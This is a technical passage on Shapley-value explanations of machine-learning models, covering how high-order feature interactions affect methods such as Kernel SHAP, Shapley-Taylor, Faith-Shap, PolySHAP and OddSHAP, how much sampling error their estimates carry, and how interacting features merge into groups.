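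If every term in a model uses at most n features, any group of more than n features has a pure contribution of zero. For any given term, such a group contains at least one feature i that the term does not use. Each subset of the group without i can be paired with the same subset plus i. The term has the same average for both subsets, and the two averages have opposite signs in the sum that defines the pure contribution, so they cancel.

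Bordt and von Luxburg then show that three families of explanation have the same form. Each gives a group its own pure contribution plus some share of the pure contributions of groups larger than n. If groups larger than n have no pure contributions, all three families give the group only its own pure contribution.

The recovered terms may not match those in the formula as written. For a product x₁x₂ whose features have averages μ₁ and μ₂, an explanation of order two assigns (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) to the pair and the remainder to x₁, x₂ and the baseline.

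For n = 1, this is the earlier result that Shapley values recover additive models, no matter how sharply the main effects curve or jump. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by training an additive model on US census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. For one feature, Kernel SHAP's values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. That curve had steps, and a tangent would have been flat between them.

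### The condition on the value function

The cancellation in the proof requires that learning the value of feature i not change the average of a term that doesn't involve i. This always holds when the value function samples absent features independently of the known ones, as Kernel SHAP does. When it samples them conditional on the known ones, the theorem also requires the features to be independent.

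Bordt and von Luxburg give a counterexample with the additive model x₁ + x₂, in which both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x₁ is

(1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂

With ρ = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the Shapley values are 1.4 and −0.4, although the model's terms are 1 and 0. Knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8, so learning that x₂ is 0 lowers the expected prediction. The correlation in the data therefore creates an interaction in the conditional value function.

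The choice of value function also affects explanations with interaction terms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that with an unconditional value function, Shapley-Taylor values, one of the three families in the theorem, always assign zero to features that the model ignores. This is not guaranteed with a conditional value function.

### Experiments on higher-order models

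Bordt and von Luxburg used checkerboard functions to test how well an explanation can recover interactions of known order. A checkerboard function divides the range of each of k features into numbered cells and outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of the cell numbers is even or odd, so it consists of a single k-way interaction. They computed explanations of order ten using 100 to 1,000,000 samples for each value of v(S).

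With too few samples, the explanations contained lower-order effects that the function did not have. These effects disappeared with more samples for the three-way checkerboard. The seven-way interaction was easy to detect, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. Calculating its pure contribution requires adding and subtracting 128 averages, compared with eight for a three-way interaction, so small errors in the averages can build up. An explanation can therefore be inaccurate even if its order is high enough to represent the interaction.

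The same thing happened on the commuting data with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. With 500 rows of background data, the explanation included false fourth- and fifth-order interactions. With 5,000 rows, it was broadly similar to the explanation from all 133,549 rows, though many of the small higher-order terms were still imprecise.

A second nearest-neighbour classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its ordinary Shapley values (order one) for age included the effects of interactions with other features, so they varied widely among people of the same age. The spread narrowed at orders two and four, and at order ten, the number of features in the data, the values for age fell on a single curve. A random forest trained on the same data also relied heavily on high-order interactions.

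Bordt and von Luxburg warn that a model with high-order interactions is not necessarily hard to explain. For example, listing the training examples behind a nearest-neighbour prediction can explain it, even though a sum of feature contributions describes it poorly.

### Three explanations of one Titanic passenger

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek trained a random forest to predict Titanic passengers' survival from their age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a survival probability of 0.964. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down fixes the features one at a time in a chosen order and attributes to each feature the resulting change in the average prediction.

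| Method | Sex | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the disagreement to an interaction between age and class. The two Break Down rows support this well, because they differ only in feature order, which makes no difference in an additive model. Being two years old adds 0.27 when Break Down has fixed only the boy's sex, but 0.81 when it has also fixed his class. The difference of about 0.55 is the size of the age–class interaction for male passengers. SHAP's value for age is an average over all six feature orders, including these two.

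Their own method, iBreakDown, gives age and class a joint contribution of 0.535. The contributions in each SHAP and Break Down row sum to about 0.56, so the joint contribution leaves about 0.02 for sex. Yet Break Down gave sex −0.19 when sex came first in the order. Sex must therefore interact with age or class too, and one joint term does not describe everything the forest does.

The case is weaker for LIME, which can differ from SHAP even on an additive model because it measures contributions from a different baseline and may group numerical values into bins. Its value of 0.41 for sex is also hard to explain by interactions, since Break Down's values of −0.19 and 0.02 are both far below it. Reversing the signs of all three LIME values would give 0.16 for age, −0.41 for sex and 0.03 for class, which is about what we would expect if being young raised the chance of survival and being male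 lowered it. The table may therefore list LIME's contributions to the prediction of death rather than survival.

In their benchmark on 28 datasets, Gosiewska and Biecek state that about 71% of their 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. Interactions appeared in 51% of the explanations for random forests, 46% for boosted trees that allowed three-way interactions and 33% for boosted trees that allowed only pairwise ones. Even for boosted trees that allowed no interactions, 15% of the explanations contained them.

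### Adding interaction terms

One way to address the problem is to give interactions their own numbers. The three families in Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem all do this, and they differ only when the model contains interactions of higher order than the explanation can include.

n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, start from ordinary Shapley values and add larger groups step by step. At each step, they adjust the numbers for smaller groups so that the total still equals the prediction minus the baseline.

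*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines Shapley-Taylor values, which give each group of fewer than n features only its pure contribution, excluding higher-order effects. The method divides any interaction of more than n features equally among the groups of exactly n features within it.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding a coefficient for every group of up to n features. It fits these coefficients to all the coalitions, using Kernel SHAP's weights.

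A four-way product of zero-mean features shows the difference. All numbers in the table are relative to the product, so the true value is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise. The error is the sum of squared differences over the other coalitions, weighted as in Kernel SHAP.

| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | Value implied for three features | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
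| Ordinary Shapley | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| n-Shapley, order two | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Adding pairwise terms to the explanation removes most of the error, although the model has no pairwise interactions. These terms only approximate a four-way interaction, so a user who read them literally would believe in six interactions that don't exist. An explanation of order four would assign 1 to the group of four features and 0 to everything else.

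n-Shapley and Faith-Shap fit the coalitions better than Shapley-Taylor here, but they give negative numbers to features that have no main effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to such results. For a model with three main effects of 1 and a three-way product with coefficient c, they expect each feature to keep its 1 and each pair to receive c/3, as in Shapley-Taylor. The older Shapley interaction index, from which n-Shapley values take their largest groups, gives each pair c/2. The three pairs then total 1.5c, and the numbers for single features must fall to compensate.

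Tsai and colleagues make the opposite complaint with an example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a larger group of s people earns s minus 0.2 for each pair in it. Five people therefore earn 3, but all 11 together earn 0. Shapley-Taylor values of order two are zero for every person and every pair, so they don't reflect what groups of intermediate size earn. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which implies that a group of five earns 2.84.

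Shapley-Taylor is better for reading lower-order terms without contamination from higher-order interactions, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting the model's output when some features are missing. The two methods give the same result if the explanation order is at least as high as the order of the model's largest interaction.

Scores for pairs of features can reveal effects that scores for single features miss. For a film review that said readers "won't be disappointed", Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the interaction capturing the negation accounted for 78% of the change in a sentiment model's score.

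### The cost of higher orders

A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 triples. An explanation of order two therefore contains 5,050 numbers besides the baseline, and one of order three contains 166,750. Many may be zero, but to find out which, the user has to compute them or know enough about the model to rule them out.

Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate all 2ᵈ coalitions of d features, which limits their method to small numbers of features. Faith-Shap can use a sample of them, but an ordinary regression needs at least about as many coalitions as coefficients. By default, Kernel SHAP uses 2,248 coalitions for 100 features, fewer than half as many as an explanation of order two would need.

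For their text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues first picked a few influential features and then looked for interactions among those. This saves a lot of computation, but it can miss important features if the first step uses ordinary Shapley values. In the example with x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, that step would discard x₁, the only feature in both interactions.

Long explanations are also hard to display. Bordt and von Luxburg's charts split each interaction equally among its features and use colour to show its order. A reader can see that a feature takes part in three-way interactions, but often can't tell which other features are involved.

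Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, suggest a less compute-intensive check before using Shapley values, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, one number per feature is probably adequate. On bicycle hire data, an additive model left 17.4% of the variation in demand unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. Adding a few low-order interactions, including one between the hour and whether it was a working day, reduced the additive model's figure to 6.2%.

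Models limited to low-order terms were less accurate than a neural network at identifying bird species from photographs. The neural network was correct in 65.0% of cases. An additive model that treated each image patch separately was correct in 33.2%, and allowing interactions within blocks of three by three patches raised this only to 46.8%.

Matching accuracy is weak evidence, because two models can be equally accurate and still use the features differently. Comparing predictions is better, because it tests whether an additive model can reproduce the model being explained. A gap is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the additive model needs better training, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge.

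### The defence that Shapley values divide credit fairly

A defender of Shapley values could reply that they are meant to divide a payoff fairly, not to recover a model's terms. The features in the product x₁x₂…x_k have an effect only when all of them are present, so equal shares are the only division that treats them alike and distributes the whole amount.

Shapley values of 1/k are not wrong, because a four-way product contains no separate true contribution for each feature that they could misstate. The values don't show the interaction, but that may not matter to someone who needs to divide a total, for example to report how much of a prediction each data supplier's features account for.

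The defence is much less convincing for most other uses. Features do not receive a payoff, so the numbers matter only because of what people conclude from them. An applicant refused a loan may want to know what would happen if her income rose. The models x₁x₂ and −0.25x₁ + 0.4x₂ can have identical shares but give very different answers to that question, so a division can be fair without predicting the model's behaviour.

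It also conflicts with another common justification for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP as an additive approximation of the model, and Tsai and colleagues describe Shapley values as the most faithful linear fit to the coalitions' values. By that standard, any gap between the fit and those values is an error. For a product of k zero-mean features, even the best additive fit that matches the full prediction assigns (k − 1)/k of the product's value to a coalition missing one feature, although that coalition's true value is zero.

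## Interaction order and sampling error in Shapley estimates

When a model's formula isn't available, Shapley values for more than a few dozen features have to be estimated from a sample, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on the order of the interactions. The calculations below take the value function v(S) as given, so they leave out errors from the background data.

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions of features. The main alternative, permutation sampling, samples orders in which the features can be added and averages what each feature contributes across those orders.

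Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling usually become more accurate with paired sampling, which uses each sample together with its opposite. Kernel SHAP evaluates each coalition S along with its complement S′, the features not in S. Permutation sampling runs each feature order forwards and backwards.

### Interactions of order two

Suppose a payoff of 1 requires two features. In any order, whichever of the two joins second gets the whole payoff. In the reverse order the other one gets it, so averaging the two orders gives each feature 1/2, its exact Shapley value. Other features make no difference, wherever they join.

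A feature's main effect adds the same amount whenever the feature joins the coalition. An interaction between two features adds its effect when the second of them joins, so averaging over one order and its reverse splits that effect equally between them, as the Shapley value does. These two orders therefore give exact Shapley values for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. This claim already appeared in SHAP's documentation, but Mayer and Wüthrich found no published proof and supplied one. With 100 features, the calculation needs only 200 of the roughly 10³⁰ coalitions.

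In the earlier example, f = x₁ + x₂x₃ at the input (0.5, 0.8, −0.5), the features add 0.5, 0 and −0.4 if they join in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. In the reverse order, x₃ adds 0, x₂ adds −0.4 and x₁ adds 0.5. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives 0.5 for x₁ and −0.2 each for x₂ and x₃, which are the exact Shapley values.

Mayer and Wüthrich also proved a similar result for Kernel SHAP. When coalitions come in pairs, the regression in effect fits the average of what S adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to its complement:

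½ [v(S) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(N) − v(S′)]

Here N is the set of all features. If S contains one of two interacting features and S′ contains the other, adding S to the empty coalition contributes none of the interaction, while adding it to S′ contributes all of it. The average of these two contributions is half the interaction, which is the Shapley value of the interacting feature in S. An additive explanation can therefore fit all these averages perfectly, and d − 1 suitable pairs of coalitions are enough to determine the explanation.

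The limit of two applies to the order of interactions in the value function. When an explainer draws absent features independently of the known ones, the value function's interactions have no higher order than the model's. The output scale also matters because the probabilities from a logistic regression can contain interactions of every order.

### Interactions of order three and above

If the payoff is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 credits the whole payoff to feature 3, and the reverse order credits it all to feature 1. Averaging the two orders gives features 1, 2 and 3 estimates of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, but their Shapley values are 1/3 each.

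When an interaction of k features is evaluated in one order and its reverse, the first and last of those features to join each get an average of 1/2, and the others get 0. Averaged over many random pairs of this kind, every feature's estimate approaches the correct value of 1/k. Mayer and Wüthrich give the standard error with n pairs as σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of an estimate from one pair. For this payoff, σ² = (k − 2)/(2k²).

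| Interaction order | Shapley value of each feature | Standard error from one pair | Pairs needed for a 5% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1,600 |

The absolute error hardly changes between interaction orders three and ten, but the relative error grows because each feature's share gets smaller. In a model with 100 features, each pair of feature orderings requires 198 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 200 pairs require about 40,000 coalitions and 1,600 pairs about 317,000.

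Pairing each feature ordering with its reverse also helps less as the interaction order rises. Compared with two unrelated orderings, a pair eliminates the variance for a second-order interaction, halves it for a third-order one, and reduces it by only 11% for a tenth-order one.

The exact result for order two gives a simple check for higher-order interactions. If different pairs of feature orderings give different Shapley estimates, the value function must contain an interaction of order three or more. Agreement between a few pairs is weaker evidence that it contains none, because the pairs can agree by chance.

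### Additive recovery

Permutation sampling makes errors only in dividing an interaction among the features involved. Suppose a model is the sum of several parts that share no features. The features in each part together contribute exactly that part's total, whatever order they are added in. Their estimated contributions therefore have the correct sum, even if the estimate uses only one order. Mayer and Wüthrich call this property additive recovery.

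They illustrate it with a value function of five features. Two of them interact only with each other, and the other three form a separate part with a third-order interaction. One random order and its reverse gave these results:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One pair of orders | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

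The values for features 1 and 2 are exact. The estimate for feature 4 is more than twice the correct value, but the last three estimates still add up to the correct total of 0.272. Paired Kernel SHAP does not confine errors to the last three features. With 100 random pairs of coalitions, it gave feature 1 an incorrect value of −0.859, although that feature does not interact with the last three.

A smaller example shows how an interaction can affect the estimate for an unrelated feature. Suppose the payoff is 1 when features 2, 3 and 4 are all present and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 has no effect. Suppose also that Kernel SHAP happens to sample only {2}, {3} and {4} with their complements. Each of these three features adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to its complement, so the regression gives each of them 1/2. The contributions must sum to 1, which leaves −1/2 for feature 1.

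If Kernel SHAP instead samples {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} with their complements, every feature gets 1/4. With all seven complementary pairs and the correct weights, the errors cancel, and the features get 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Kernel SHAP would evaluate every coalition anyway in a model with four features, but in larger models the errors from the sampled coalitions rarely cancel exactly.

Permutation sampling gives feature 1 its correct value of zero every time. With the full background data, it would therefore get a perfect score on every model in Carmichael and Scheirer's test from a single order, because the test compares only the sums for groups of connected features. Its estimates for individual features could still be very inaccurate.

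### The error formula for Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP's sampling error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for a large number of samples n, the estimates φ̂ are approximately normally distributed around the exact Shapley values φ:

√n (φ̂ − φ) → Normal(0, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹)

J is the average of zzᵀ, and I is the average of r²zzᵀ. The vector z records which features are in a coalition, after the regression uses the fixed total to eliminate one unknown. The residual r is the difference between the coalition's value and the value predicted from the exact Shapley values. With paired sampling, n is the number of pairs, and r is the residual for the averaged values described above.

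In an additive model, every residual in the formula is zero, so sampling causes no error. When features interact, the residuals determine how many samples the user needs. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, whatever the interaction order. The number of possible coalitions does not appear in the formula.

Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a value function with four features, repeating the sampling 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The formula was accurate even at the smallest size, 256 samples. A user can also estimate J and I from the sampled coalitions, and so report a standard error with each contribution.

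The formula also gives the typical error for a feature that isn't part of an interaction. The table below assumes 100 features, 2,248 randomly drawn coalitions (Kernel SHAP's default) and one interaction that adds its full value only when all its features are present. Errors are percentages of that value.

| Interaction order | Kernel SHAP, unpaired | Kernel SHAP, paired | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
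| 2 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0 |

Permutation sampling is not necessarily better. The same budget allows only 11 pairs of feature orderings, so the estimate for each feature in a third-order interaction has a standard error of about 7% of the interaction's value, compared with 1.5% for paired Kernel SHAP. But Kernel SHAP also has small errors for the other 97 features. Summed over all 100 features, the squared errors of the two methods are about the same.

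Mayer and Wüthrich found a similar trade-off for a value function with ten features. Permutation sampling was more accurate for a given number of samples, but each sample required 20 evaluations, compared with two for Kernel SHAP. After they adjusted for the number of evaluations, Kernel SHAP was more accurate. They still prefer permutation sampling for identifying which features interact, because of additive recovery.

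The variation between orders can reveal such groups. If two features belong to separate parts of a model, the errors in their estimates are uncorrelated. In an example with nine features, the matrix of these correlations split into three blocks that matched the model's three parts. With real samples, the correlations between blocks would be only approximately zero. Paired orders would miss any group that has only second-order interactions, because its estimates never vary. Single orders are therefore better for finding such groups.

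### SHAP's errors on synthetic models

These results suggest one way interaction order could have increased SHAP's errors in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiment. If their version of SHAP paired its coalitions, its estimates would have had no sampling error for models whose interactions were all second-order, but third-order interactions would have introduced errors, including in the sums for unrelated groups. Without pairing, second-order interactions would have caused such errors too.

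One ordinary third-order interaction would have little effect. At 1.1%, an interaction worth 0.2 would change the estimate for an unrelated feature by about 0.002. But the quotients in some of the synthetic models can be very large, and an interaction worth 50 would typically cause an error of about 0.6 in the estimate for every unrelated feature.

With the default budget, this could affect only models with more than 11 features. Rerunning the test with permutation sampling, which has no sampling error in the group sums, would show how much sampling error contributed.

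### PolySHAP

One way to reduce sampling error is to include interactions in the regression. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add a coefficient for each group of features in a chosen list. The regression minimises

Σ k(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ_T]²

where the inner sum covers the single features and listed groups T that lie entirely within S. As in Kernel SHAP, the coefficients must sum to v(N) − v(∅). PolySHAP then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members:

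Shapley value of feature i = φᵢ + Σ φ_T / |T|

The sum is over the listed groups T that contain feature i, and |T| is the number of features in T. For the payoff that requires features 2, 3 and 4, a regression that includes the group {2,3,4} can give that group a coefficient of 1 and every other term a coefficient of 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 then get 1/3 each, and feature 1 gets 0.

When the list contains all groups up to a given size, the regression is the same as Faith-Shap's. But PolySHAP uses the group coefficients only to estimate ordinary Shapley values, so its final explanation has one number per feature. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values whichever groups are on the list. A poor choice of groups can slow convergence.

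They also prove that, with paired sampling, adding every pair of features to the regression does not change the estimated Shapley values, so paired Kernel SHAP gives the same result with far fewer coefficients. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's result to models with interactions of any order. Higher-order interactions still cause errors, but adding pairwise terms can't reduce them.

The experiments covered 15 models with 8 to 101 features, including random forests, image classifiers and a language model that rates film reviews. They tested explanations of 30 predictions per model, using up to 20,000 coalitions. Pairing alone reduced Kernel SHAP's mean squared error by a factor of about 11 for a model of census data, but by only about a third for the language model.

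With paired sampling, adding all third-order terms had equally uneven effects:

| Model | Features | Kernel SHAP's mean squared error | PolySHAP's, order three | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 15 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | About 1,900-fold |
| Census data | 14 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | About 60-fold |
| Film reviews | 14 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% |

The number of features is nearly the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the language model relies on higher-order interactions than the two random forests do.

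Adding interaction terms can also make the estimates much worse. For a health survey with 79 features, the regression with all pairs had 3,160 coefficients to estimate from 3,174 coalitions. Without paired sampling, its mean squared error was about 20 times that of ordinary Kernel SHAP. In models with 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small share of the third-order terms, and the gains were modest.

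### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation of why pairing works. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

odd part = ½ [v(S) − v(S′)]

even part = ½ [v(S) + v(S′)]

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement. In the formula for a feature's Shapley value, a coalition and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the even part cancels and only the odd part affects the Shapley value. Paired sampling makes the regression fit the two parts separately, which stops the even part from causing errors.

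To separate the parts, OddSHAP uses Fourier terms. The term c_T equals 1 if a coalition contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. It belongs to the odd part if T has an odd number of features and to the even part otherwise. A payoff of 1 that requires features 1 and 2 is

¼ (1 − c₁ − c₂ + c₁₂)

Its odd part, −¼c₁ − ¼c₂, has no interaction term, so an additive regression can fit it exactly. If the payoff requires three features, it is

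⅛ (1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃ − c₁₂₃)

The errors that remain in paired Kernel SHAP come from the term c₁₂₃, which is odd and which an additive regression can't fit. A payoff that requires four features also has odd terms for single features and triples, but its fourth-order term is even. With paired sampling, a regression of order four therefore gives the same Shapley values as one of order three. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for every odd order and the even order above it.

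Leaving out the even terms saves a great deal. With 100 features, there are about 4.1 million terms up to order four, of which only 161,800 are odd. That is still far too many to estimate from a few thousand coalitions, so OddSHAP selects the most important ones:

1. It samples coalitions in pairs and evaluates them.
2. It fits a set of decision trees that predict a coalition's value from the features it contains, and finds the largest odd interaction terms in the trees.
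3. It fits a regression with those terms and all the single-feature terms, and calculates Shapley values from the coefficients.

By default, OddSHAP's regression has one coefficient for every ten sampled coalitions. If the budget is less than ten times the number of features, OddSHAP skips the regression and uses the trees' Shapley values.

The decision trees only determine which terms the final regression includes. As with PolySHAP, this regression converges to the exact Shapley values even if the trees predict the coalitions' values poorly.

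### How much OddSHAP improves the estimates

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight models with 14 to 101 features, again with 30 predictions per model and up to 20,000 coalitions. The models were an image classifier, a language model and six sets of boosted trees. With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of the 11 methods compared. But RegressionMSR, which also fits decision trees but then corrects their errors without a second regression, was slightly more accurate for the image classifier and the language model.

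OddSHAP's largest gains were over LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP without interaction terms. With 10,000 coalitions and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 6 for every model shown, and by a factor of 62 for a model of breast cancer data with 30 features. The comparison omits the house-price model because its improvement was so large.

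These factors refer to squared errors, so a 62-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 6-fold reduction makes it about 2.4 times smaller. The benchmark treats each value function as exact, so a user with a small or unsuitable background sample would see less improvement in the final explanation.

Adding terms can reduce accuracy, as it did when OddSHAP used one coefficient for every two coalitions. Each pair of coalitions provides only one equation for the odd part, so 10,000 coalitions give 5,000 equations for 5,000 coefficients. That leaves no extra equations to average out the effects of omitted interactions.

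The same loss of equations means pairing is not guaranteed to help. In an additive model, for example, the complement of a coalition provides no new information, so evaluating it wastes a query. In the experiments with 10,000 coalitions, however, paired sampling was more accurate for every model. OddSHAP's running time, which grows with the cube of the budget, is a more practical limit. Beyond 10,000 coalitions, most of that time is spent solving the regression. For large budgets, Fumagalli and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the number of terms.

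The clearest evidence that interaction order matters comes from FFD-RD, a rival method that assumes there are no interactions of order five or above. Compared with OddSHAP's at the same budget, its mean squared error was less than a sixth as large for the breast cancer model but about 35 times as large for the language model. Fumagalli and colleagues used 100,000 coalitions per model to estimate how much each interaction order contributed to the value function. Terms above order five were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the language model and the image classifier.

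## The number of interaction effects

Fifty pairwise interactions and one fifty-way interaction both make a model far from additive, but they cause different problems for an explainer. The number of interactions is also easy to confuse with their strength and their overlap. Strength is the share of the variation in the model's output that the interactions produce, and overlap is the extent to which they share features. The models x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ each have two pairwise interactions, but only those in the second model share a feature. The model 3x₁x₂ has a single interaction, which is three times as large as the x₁x₂ interaction in the other two models.

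### Number, strength and overlap

When interactions share no features, their number makes little difference to exact Shapley values. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, x₁ and x₂ have the same Shapley values as in x₁x₂ alone. Adding more such pairs doesn't change how much information a reader loses about each one.

The number of pairwise interactions doesn't affect sampling error either if Kernel SHAP evaluates coalitions together with their complements, because Mayer and Wüthrich's exact result holds for any number of them. Errors from third-order interactions do add up. With 100 features and the default budget, one such interaction typically shifts the contribution of an unrelated feature by 1.1% of the interaction's value. Fifty interactions of equal size and random sign typically shift it by √50 times as much, or about 8% of one interaction's value.

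Tests that increase the number of interactions often increase their combined strength too. Carmichael and Scheirer add each new interaction to their synthetic models without shrinking the others. If every term were a single feature or a product of two features, going from 0.167 to 0.5 interactions per active feature would raise the interactions' share of the variance from 5% to 14%. An explainer that misses interactions would then do worse even if it handled each one as well as before.

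Adding interactions that share a feature can make a model either easier or harder to describe with one number per feature. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) points out that an additive explanation includes the part of each interaction that an additive model can fit and leaves out only a pure-interaction residual. If two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their product has main effects of 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂, and the residual accounts for 14% of the variance. The sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + … + x₁x₁₁ has ten interactions, but each adds 0.5x₁ to the main effect of x₁, so the residual's share falls to 3%. If half of the ten terms have a minus sign, their contributions to the main effect of x₁ cancel and the share rises to 25%.

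### Cancellation

Overlapping interactions with opposite signs can also cancel within a single explanation. Take the model

f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃

with independent features that average zero, at the input (1, 0.5, 0.5). The two interactions contribute 0.5 and −0.5. Shapley values split each one equally between its features, so x₂ gets 0.25, x₃ gets −0.25, and x₁ gets 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The only feature that takes part in both interactions receives the same value as a feature that the model ignores.

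The zero is correct in one sense, because replacing x₁ with its average would leave the prediction at 0. But x₁ controls how much the other two features matter. If x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0, the prediction drops by 0.5 when x₁ is 1 and doesn't change when x₁ is 0. The Shapley value averages x₁'s contributions to different coalitions, which include +0.5 when x₁ joins x₂ alone and −0.5 when it joins x₃ alone.

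MatchEffects can't detect the loss. The three features form one group with a true total of 0, and three quite different explanations all have that total:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Tangent at the input | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

An explanation of order two would give 0.5 to the pair x₁ and x₂, and −0.5 to the pair x₁ and x₃.

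Cancellation becomes more severe as a feature takes part in more interactions. If x₁ belongs to m pairwise interactions, each worth 0.5 or −0.5 at random, its Shapley value is typically about 0.25√m in size, compared with 0.25m if all the signs agreed. With 16 interactions, the typical size is about 1 instead of 4, and with 100 it is about 2.5 instead of 25. Examining many inputs helps because the interactions rarely cancel in the same way at each one.

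### How overlap merges comparisons

Overlap also changes what a grouped test measures. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, MatchEffects compares three sums, one per group. Adding x₂x₃ merges two groups, and adding x₄x₅ as well leaves one. The table shows the Euclidean distance for two sets of errors in the original three groups, assuming the explainer makes no errors on the added interactions.

| Model | Groups | Errors of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 | Errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 |
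|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With x₂x₃ | 2 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| With x₂x₃ and x₄x₅ | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The explainer's errors are the same in every row. Merging hides errors that offset each other and magnifies errors in the same direction.

### Random interactions as a network

Carmichael and Scheirer's generator picks its pairs or triples at random, so the theory of random graphs can predict how many groups will merge. Treat each active feature as a point and each interaction as a link that joins k points, where k is the interaction order. With n active features and m interactions, a feature belongs to

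c = km/n

interactions on average. Now start from one feature and follow its links. Each interaction leads to k − 1 other features, and each of those belongs to about c further interactions. Every feature therefore leads to about c(k − 1) new ones. If this number is below 1, the search soon runs out and the groups stay small. Above 1, it can keep going until it has reached a fixed share of all the features. The threshold is

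m = n / [k(k − 1)]

which is n/2 for pairs and n/6 for triples.

The size of the large group follows from similar reasoning. Let ρ be the chance that a feature is outside it. The feature stays outside only if each of its interactions contains no member of the large group, and the chance of this for one interaction is ρᵏ⁻¹. In a large network, the number of interactions per feature follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, so

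ρ = exp[−c(1 − ρᵏ⁻¹)]

Behrisch, Coja-Oghlan and Kang (2007), in *Local Limit Theorems and Number of Connected Hypergraphs*, state this threshold and equation for links of any fixed size. If there are one third as many triples as features, c is 1 and the solution is ρ = 0.45, since exp(0.45² − 1) = 0.45, so the large group contains 55% of the features. If there are half as many triples as features, c is 1.5 and ρ is 0.24, so the large group contains 76% of the features.

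Applied to the generator's settings for a model with 100 active features, the calculation gives roughly the following.

| Interactions per active feature | Groups, pairs | Largest group, pairs | Groups, triples | Largest group, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 83 | Small | 67 | At the threshold |
| 0.333 | 67 | Small | 40 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 50 | At the threshold | 24 | 76% |

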